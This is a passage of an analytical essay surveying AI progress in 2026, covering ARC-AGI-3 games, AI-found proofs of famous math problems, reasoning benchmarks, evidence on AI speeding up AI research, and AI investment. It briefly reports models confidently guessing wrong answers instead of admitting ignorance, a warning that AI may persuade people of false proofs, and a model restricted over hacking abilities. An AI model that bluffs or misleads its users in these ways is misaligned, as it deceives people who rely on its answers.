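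Models that answer without reasoning were still doing poorly on the first version in March 2026. So the sceptics were largely right about pretraining alone, which seemed to produce systems that mostly retrieve and interpolate. Reinforcement learning and inference compute were enough to remedy this, so any sceptics who thought the remedy had to come from outside deep learning were wrong.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games that come without instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models and found that they sometimes understood what a single action did but formed a false theory of the whole game. At other times they dropped a correct theory or kept a wrong one.

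Before launching the games, ARC Prize expected even a model that could finish them to need many more actions than a person. GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own memory features, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than ARC Prize's baseline from about 500 members of the public. But that run cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

Astra scored far lower in the standard harness, where it could keep only its own notes, and the gap was widest at low reasoning settings. At "low", it scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% with OpenAI's features. The network was the same both times, so the lower score probably reflects trouble carrying information between turns more than trouble working out unfamiliar rules. Outsiders still don't know how much Astra practised on similar games in training.

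### From exam questions to open problems

Mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for FrontierMath, which was supposed to be out of models' reach for years. By Todd's account, models had reached 94% by September 2026, so the test is close to saturation. It was also limited as a test of originality, because the mathematicians already knew how to solve every problem they wrote.

Epoch AI has since built a second set from unsolved problems, so no solution can have leaked into the training data. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI sorts these problems by how significant mathematicians think a solution would be. The set had grown to 50 problems by the end of July. It can be hard to decide whether the AI or a person solved a problem. Epoch AI counts one as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. In one case it withheld the credit because one of the human authors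 thought it practically impossible to draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's.

Some AI discoveries have come from fairly simple search. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic check scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of these improvements in a few months.

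### The unit distance conjecture

A year later, a result on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 changed many mathematicians' minds. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more, for a reason involving prime numbers.

Each grid point can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The difference between two points also has this form, and the points are √m apart if their difference satisfies a² + b² = m. Counting signs and order, this equation has 8 solutions for m = 5, 16 for m = 5 × 13 and 32 for m = 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime of the right kind doubles the number of solutions. Erdős chose an m with many solutions and shrank the grid so that points √m apart became 1 apart, which gave most points many neighbours at distance 1.

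His grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can achieve a fixed exponent above 1, and almost everyone believed him. The best upper limit anyone had proved was about n^(4/3).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and shortened the proof, which Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published with their reactions in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The model replaced the numbers a + bi with larger number systems called number fields, each with a degree, d, that roughly measures its size. It kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, whereas Erdős used more and more primes in one number system. In the right fields, each fixed prime splits into more factors as d rises, and these factors supply more steps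 of length exactly one. The points start as a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the steps keep their length when the lattice is projected onto the plane.

Suppose there are at most A^d points and at least C^d unit distances, with C larger than A. Then n points have at least n^(log C / log A) unit distances, and that exponent stays above 1 however large n gets. Number fields usually become more complicated as their degree rises, which would cancel the gain, but a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s provides an infinite tower of fields in which the complexity stays under control.

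The nine mathematicians' version raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that was enough to refute the conjecture. One of them, Will Sawin, later raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). That leaves a large gap below 4/3.

### Why people had missed it

Most of the ideas in the argument were old. Coding theorists had used the same towers of fields for decades, and the nine mathematicians trace other parts of the argument to earlier papers. The new step was to let the fields' degree go to infinity in a problem about points in a plane.

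Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks an unlikely set of things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that suitable towers exist. Sawin points out that any fixed number field gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so the obvious first calculation gives no sign that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields, but kept their degree bounded because letting it grow seemed "very scary".

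The model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. It went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run in which a different system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, found the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. Its operators already knew that the problem had been solved, but the run suggests that OpenAI's result wasn't just luck.

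The mathematicians disagree about how much originality this took. Arul Shankar considers the idea original and ingenious. Bloom calls it a natural but highly non-trivial extension of Erdős's grid, and notes that it brings no new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found it in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof, if anyone had thought to ask them. All of this seems consistent with very sophisticated recombination, but also with how human mathematicians get into the best journals. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

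### Six months of famous problems

Then the results started coming faster.

| Problem | Open since | Resolved in 2026 | What the result established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | False: a fixed exponent above 1 is possible |
| Navier–Stokes problem | On the Millennium Prize list since 2000 | September | The standard equations for moving fluids can break down |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | October | True: for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation is out of reach of fast algorithms |
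| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | True: the count of primes stays very close to its predicted value |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | November | True: a quantity called the permanent has no efficient formula, unlike the similar-looking determinant |

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof amid rumours among mathematicians about where it had originated, and denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On October 6 the company released 372 results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, reacted to the Unique Games proof. Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards such a proof for much of her career, and she found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. The proof relies on what she called a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the two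 codes that specialists normally use. This is the best evidence so far against the view that AI only rearranges published tools, though nobody had fully understood the proof when she wrote.

Roman Sauer had nearly the opposite experience. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. He found one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, but still called the solutions "deeply creative".

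The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. In August Claude tried to prove it and failed, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude's work led to a full proof about three months later, on November 20. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, began the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to one in which he thought two ideas could be combined. By his account, one of Claude's late suggestions was crucial. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof checker Lean endorsed the result on November 21. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers but gave up after it passed 250,000 pages, according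 to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in his field, "for now".

These cases might be unusually favourable examples, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides a broader count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. A system that could only repeat solutions from its training data would have resolved none of these problems.

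### Easy questions that models get wrong

The same generation of models still fails at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

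The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The harder measure counts a question as correct only if the model gets all four versions right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given it about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It scored higher because its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

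Those questions rarely showed that a model lacked a skill. When one of the 12 best models slipped on one version in a family, it usually answered the other three perfectly. This is close to what the sceptics predicted. A person who can count the mugs in three pictures can normally count them in a fourth, but a model sometimes can't, with no visible reason in the question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

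Errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning didn't help much with these, because the model had never picked up the relevant details from the image. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

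Direct signs of memorisation were rarer. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle and ignored the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1% of all answers, but the rate on altered riddles must be higher, because most of the questions have no well-known version. Slips in carrying out simple written procedures, the weakness Apple's puzzles exposed, came mostly from the smallest and cheapest models.

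The test is harder on AI than its name suggests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and only families in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question. Even so, people working without a calculator got just 90.8% of those original questions right, and they didn't have to answer 16 times in a row. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and had little trouble with counting objects, where the models were weakest. The models' strengths therefore differ from people's, and their errors are hard for a person to anticipate.

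### Guessing

People usually notice when a question goes beyond what they know. Models vary widely in this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one rather than "I don't know". In late 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If each model failed to answer 300 out of 1,000 questions correctly, Astra would give about 177 wrong answers and Argon about 12.

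Such a wide range suggests that guessing depends mostly on what a company rewards in training, since all these models are built with broadly the same methods. Guessing also has little to do with reliability on easy questions. Astra was the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam but the most prone to guessing of these four, so an employer who saw only its exam results would trust it too much.

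### Search, combination and insight

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it with a counterexample. A machine might find one by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

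Gowers suggested making this distinction precise by finding the shortest string of yes-or-no hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the string has k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k strings. A machine can get through the 1,024 strings that ten bits allow, but forty bits allow about a trillion. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed few hints, such as looking for a counterexample and letting the degree of the field grow. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions nobody could explain away as needing only a few hints.

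He seems to have won that bet by October. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Search and insight are also hard to distinguish. If mathematics has 10,000 useful techniques and a proof combines four of them, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose the four, even before considering how to fit them together. No computer can explore every combination properly, so a system that finds the right one must be good at judging which are promising. Much of what we call insight in a mathematician is this judgement. AI may have less of it than the best people and make up the difference with persistence and an encyclopaedic memory, which is roughly what Gowers suspected in May.

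Whether models generalise or recombine hardly matters for a forecast about mathematics, because Lean accepts a correct proof however the prover found it. It matters a great deal where answers are hard to check. A model with one good idea in a thousand is extremely valuable if a program can discard the other 999, but close to useless if a manager has to read them all. Wood warned that the published successes leave out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and that it will often be easier for AI to convince people than to be right. Outside mathematics, people would have to catch most of those errors.

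Gowers also points out that, besides solving problems, mathematicians build theories, choose definitions and decide which questions are worth asking. Nearly all the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed. No program can grade a question, so patience helps much less in choosing one. A sceptic who still thinks AI lacks insight could reasonably predict that mathematicians won't spend the next decade working on an AI's conjectures. Gowers, however, expects AI to become good at this kind of work soon too.

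## Is AI speeding up its own development?

A model that can search for proofs can also search for better ways to train its successor. If the successor is better at this, each model could speed up the development of the next. People often conflate the claims that AI speeds up AI research now, that it will soon do all of that research, and that progress will then accelerate without limit. Someone could accept that AI helps greatly today, or even expect full automation, and still doubt that progress would become explosive.

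### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also includes the computation for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models.

The loop can be weak at any stage. Models might write excellent code but lack the judgement for the rest of a researcher's job. A company might have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. Or the easy improvements might run out, so that each further improvement takes far more effort than the last.

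A simple growth model shows how strong the loop has to be. Let A be the level of a company's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computation, and let R be its research effort. The growth rate of A is then

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

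Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling A raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1), while with λ = 0.4 and the same β, it lowers the rate by about 7%. The table shows both cases from a starting pace of sixfold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of recent algorithmic progress.

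| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | +7% | −7% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | Twice the original | Half the original |
| Time for A to rise about a thousandfold | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |

In the accelerating case, the formula makes A infinite after about five and a half years. That can't happen, because every program needs some computation to do its job, so progress would have to slow down at some point. The useful question is how many doublings would come before then. Even in the slowing case, software would become a thousand times as efficient in under six years.

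### Experiments need chips

This version of the model treats research effort as if it were all labour. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, and labour can't simply replace it. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out, researchers without computation can't find out which of their ideas work, and computation without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses an equation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

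labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

Doubling the labour alone then speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling the speed through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

If research effort is such a blend and the number of chips is fixed, R rises only as A^0.55. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent on A becomes 0.55 × 0.6 − 0.5, or −0.17. Each doubling of A then slows growth by about 11%, whereas growth would accelerate without the limit on chips.

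Better software would ease the shortage somewhat. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a small test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. But this doesn't help researchers test methods whose benefits appear only in very large training runs.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that computation is scarce. The company restricted where researchers could run GPT-6 Astra because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's September report, the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting. The episode doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, which the exponent of 0.45 is meant to capture.

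### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the best-known figures from inside a company. It reports that Claude's share of the company's new code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, and that the amount of code each engineer merges per day has grown eightfold since 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

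Kwa (2026), who led METR's first paper on time horizons, estimated how much writing eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output. In one standard economic model, output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If coding was half the job, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The estimate would also be lower if extra code can't make up for slow work elsewhere. In that case, even instant coding would only double the output of someone who had spent half their time on it, because the other half of their work would take as long as before.

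Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that if this were literally true, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He considered that very unlikely.

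Anthropic too expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The essay also reports direct measurements of AI's work. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, though few tasks are easier to check than this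 one.

Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a whole research project, on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak model alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

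#### Picking the researcher's bad days

Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic's attempt has a serious selection problem because it used only moments, 129 in all, at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed various models the work up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%.

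Two equally good researchers would probably both do well on this test, since each would be tested only on moments when the other had made a mistake. Anthropic says in the essay that the comparison isn't like for like. A footnote reports that on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, AI would have the better idea roughly 42% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't say how common each kind is. The rise from 51% to 64% within five months is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments.

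### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access than other outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

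METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up covers only well-specified tasks. The public evidence for it is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

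Most of the key evidence is redacted, but it might not have settled the matter anyway. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is perhaps the most important finding for the future, and Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

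Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI plausibly explains the difference. In the public edition of an August report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private edition gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the public edition would have been more informative if it had said the speed-up was about two.

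METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic has said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

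The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz found their reaction surprising.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

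Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips, which would account for part of the speed-up. In Greenblatt's equation, if labour and computation grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up, measured in doublings. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives a rough estimate of 44%. The argument depends on whether Anthropic's research computation did grow as fast as its labour, which outsiders can't check.

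The disagreement affects whether METR's result counts against a strict view of bottlenecks. On this view, which Davidson has seen economists endorse, faster growth in labour makes little difference unless computation also grows faster. Davidson thinks the result rules this out, because Anthropic's progress doubled in speed while its computation grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right, research computation also grew faster, and the result is much weaker evidence of what labour could do without that faster growth. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computation could begin to limit progress later.

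### Agents, code and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI published its measures in September, in a report that Fortune (2026) called "unusually granular", and updated them in November. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth more than $600 at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were spending up to $23,000 a day by November. Until June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than the human researchers. In August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday.

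These figures show that researchers find agents useful, but they are weak evidence of how much more OpenAI discovers. An agent can spend a workday watching a training run or pursuing a bad idea. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

Extra experiments are also likely to be less useful than the earlier ones, because researchers tend to try their best ideas first. Suppose a team's ten best ideas each have a 10% chance of working and the next ten each have a 2% chance. Testing all twenty doubles the number of experiments but raises the expected number of successes only from 1 to 1.2. When agents make experiments easier to set up, a team will sensibly test more of its less promising ideas, so the number of experiments will rise faster than the number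 of useful results.

OpenAI makes a similar point about people's time. As agents take over the tasks they do well, the tasks they do badly take up more of each researcher's day and increasingly limit the speed of research. The company therefore doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its activity figures. Even so, its November report lists lines of code and experiments as research outputs, alongside its models' scores on a version of the ECI. Only the scores measure whether the models have improved, and they also rise when the company uses more chips.

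The most convincing evidence in the September report may be the fall in posts in one of OpenAI's main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. One team also stopped holding office hours because so few researchers came. Nobody set up the channel to measure AI, and its decline suggests that agents have removed a real source of delay, though fixing broken experiments is very different from coming up with ideas for new ones.

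A count of discoveries would be better still. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of a speed-up. Such records are hard to assemble for AI training algorithms, which matter most here, because companies keep their best methods secret.

The case that AI is now speeding up AI research is therefore strong, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The survey answers, code counts and experiment counts all overstate the effect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's assessment is stronger evidence because it starts from what the models can do. If AI accounts for only half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, progress would still be about 30% faster than it would be without AI.

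### Whether AI will soon do all the research

Davidson wrote that METR's report is strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, because AI is both better at AI research and improving at it faster than he had realised. Six days later, he revised this to make it conditional on taking METR's report at face value.

Sceptics can point to the work that people still have to do. Planning makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents write, and models usually lose to researchers who are already on the right track. Early results from InnovationEval suggest that AI can't yet automate AI research. Wiblin adds that coding takes up less of the staff's time as AI takes it over, and that important, messy parts of the work could take many years longer to automate.

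Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of genius. Ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says Claude is now very good at that kind of work. This accurately describes much of the progress covered so far. But a company always has more problems and promising ideas than it can pursue, and somebody has to choose among them. Anthropic itself writes that its staff, working with capable models, now have far more ideas and projects than the company can handle.

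Partial automation can still matter. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old pace, research labour would become 20 times as productive. Anthropic has already run into a milder form of this limit, because agents now write code faster than people can review it.

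The evidence suggests that AI will soon do most of the hands-on work of AI research, and at Anthropic it arguably does already. The evidence that AI will soon choose the goals too is much weaker. It is mainly that models are getting better at picking the next step, but they were tested at moments selected because a person had picked badly. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

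### Whether progress would keep accelerating

If acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, as Cotra's subtitle puts it. But the recent doubling in pace doesn't measure the feedback loop in the growth model. Within about a year, AI went from supplying a modest part of these companies' research labour to running for more hours than their staff. That one-time step could double the pace of progress even if λ were smaller than β. Once AI does nearly all the work, its labour can grow only as fast as software and chips allow. If λ − β were 0.1, software would have to double ten times before the pace doubled again.

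Davidson considers the loop more likely to accelerate than he did before METR's report, but thinks it "still could go either way". Better models have produced much more research labour than he expected. He has also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given amount of effort produces, because reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier for a time. He points out that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to raise their estimate of at least one stage of the loop. If they doubt that AI supplied the extra labour, they should conclude that improvements are easier to find than they thought.

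He also expects that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated after that. For people planning the next few years, this initial speedup may matter more than whether the feedback loop is explosive.

Past data could in principle show which exponent is larger, but the data available now are consistent with either answer. When A grows at a steady rate, R^λ × A^(−β) stays constant, so λ/β equals the number of times A doubles in a year divided by the number of times R doubles. If A grows sixfold a year, it doubles about 2.6 times. If research effort has grown fourfold a year, or two doublings, the ratio is 1.3 and an automated loop would speed up. If effort has grown eightfold a year, or three doublings, the ratio is 0.86 and the loop would slow down. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast their research effort has grown, and published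 estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

A direct test would hold a company's research chips constant while its AI labour kept growing, and track how much computation it needed to reach a fixed level of ability. After software efficiency had doubled five times, which would take about two years at today's pace, it would be growing 1.4 times as fast as at the start if progress were accelerating and 0.7 times as fast if it were slowing. That difference should be visible even in noisy data, but no leading company is likely to hold its research chips constant for two years.

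The company could run a smaller version of this experiment by randomly assigning some research teams more agents and others more chips, then counting how many of each team's improvements were used in the next full-size training run. That would measure how well labour substitutes for computation, the point on which Davidson and Tadepalli disagree most. Without such an experiment, the question may stay open until the supply of chips grows more slowly, perhaps around 2030. If software progress still accelerates then, labour will have been enough to drive it without rapid growth in computation.

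## What has AI done to the economy so far?

The supply of chips will keep growing only while investors expect AI to be profitable. Arguments about whether it will be often confuse investment, revenue and productivity. Spending on data centres reflects what companies hope to earn, while revenue reflects what customers will pay now. High spending on data centres or AI services does not prove that productivity has risen, meaning that the economy produces more with the same labour and equipment.

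The same dollar can also count as revenue for several companies. A business pays Anthropic for Claude, Anthropic pays part of that money to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends part of its share on chips. Adding up the sales of Anthropic, the cloud company and the chipmaker counts some of the money three times.

### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but the total leaves out some of the data centre space they lease. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, estimates that the AI buildout averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the buildouts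 of railways, electrification or telecoms. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, and Xinhua reports that about 93% of it came from data centres.

The four companies have paid for much of this out of their profits, but that is getting harder. The cash they had left after investment was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In June, JPMorgan forecast that in 2027 they would invest more than $1.1 trillion and bring in more than $900 billion from their operations (Fortune, 2026). If both figures are about right, the companies will have to borrow or use their savings.

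AI revenue is much smaller than this spending but has grown fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

More recent figures are run rates, which scale up a short period's revenue to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

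Revenue growth has slowed. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculated that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. The latest figures total about $131 billion, up 25% in roughly three months. Revenue would have grown more than sixfold in a year at the pace up to August. At the latest pace it would grow about 2.4-fold, which is still very unusual for companies of this size.

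Slower revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean people are using AI less. OpenAI has lost ground partly because early testers disliked GPT-6.2 and rivals offered alternatives. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Such competition benefits users at the sellers' expense.

### What the investment has to earn

Google estimates that its servers last six years. An investor who spends $100 on such a server and wants a 10% return needs to earn about $23 a year from it after paying for electricity and staff. The same investment in a building that lasts 20 years needs to bring in only about $12 a year. AI companies therefore have to earn their money back quickly, and each new year of investment adds to what they must earn.

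*How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026) estimated in January that AI might have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10% return. That is equivalent to charging every iPhone user $35 a month. According to *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* (McGeever, 2026), the consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need about $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 to support projected spending, but could identify uses worth only $1.2–1.8 trillion.

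You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Revenue would have to almost double every year for five years to reach $6 trillion by 2031. That is slower than the market's recent growth, so the target isn't absurd. But $6 trillion is about a twentieth of today's world economy, and customers would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI was already raising output or replacing labour on a very large scale.

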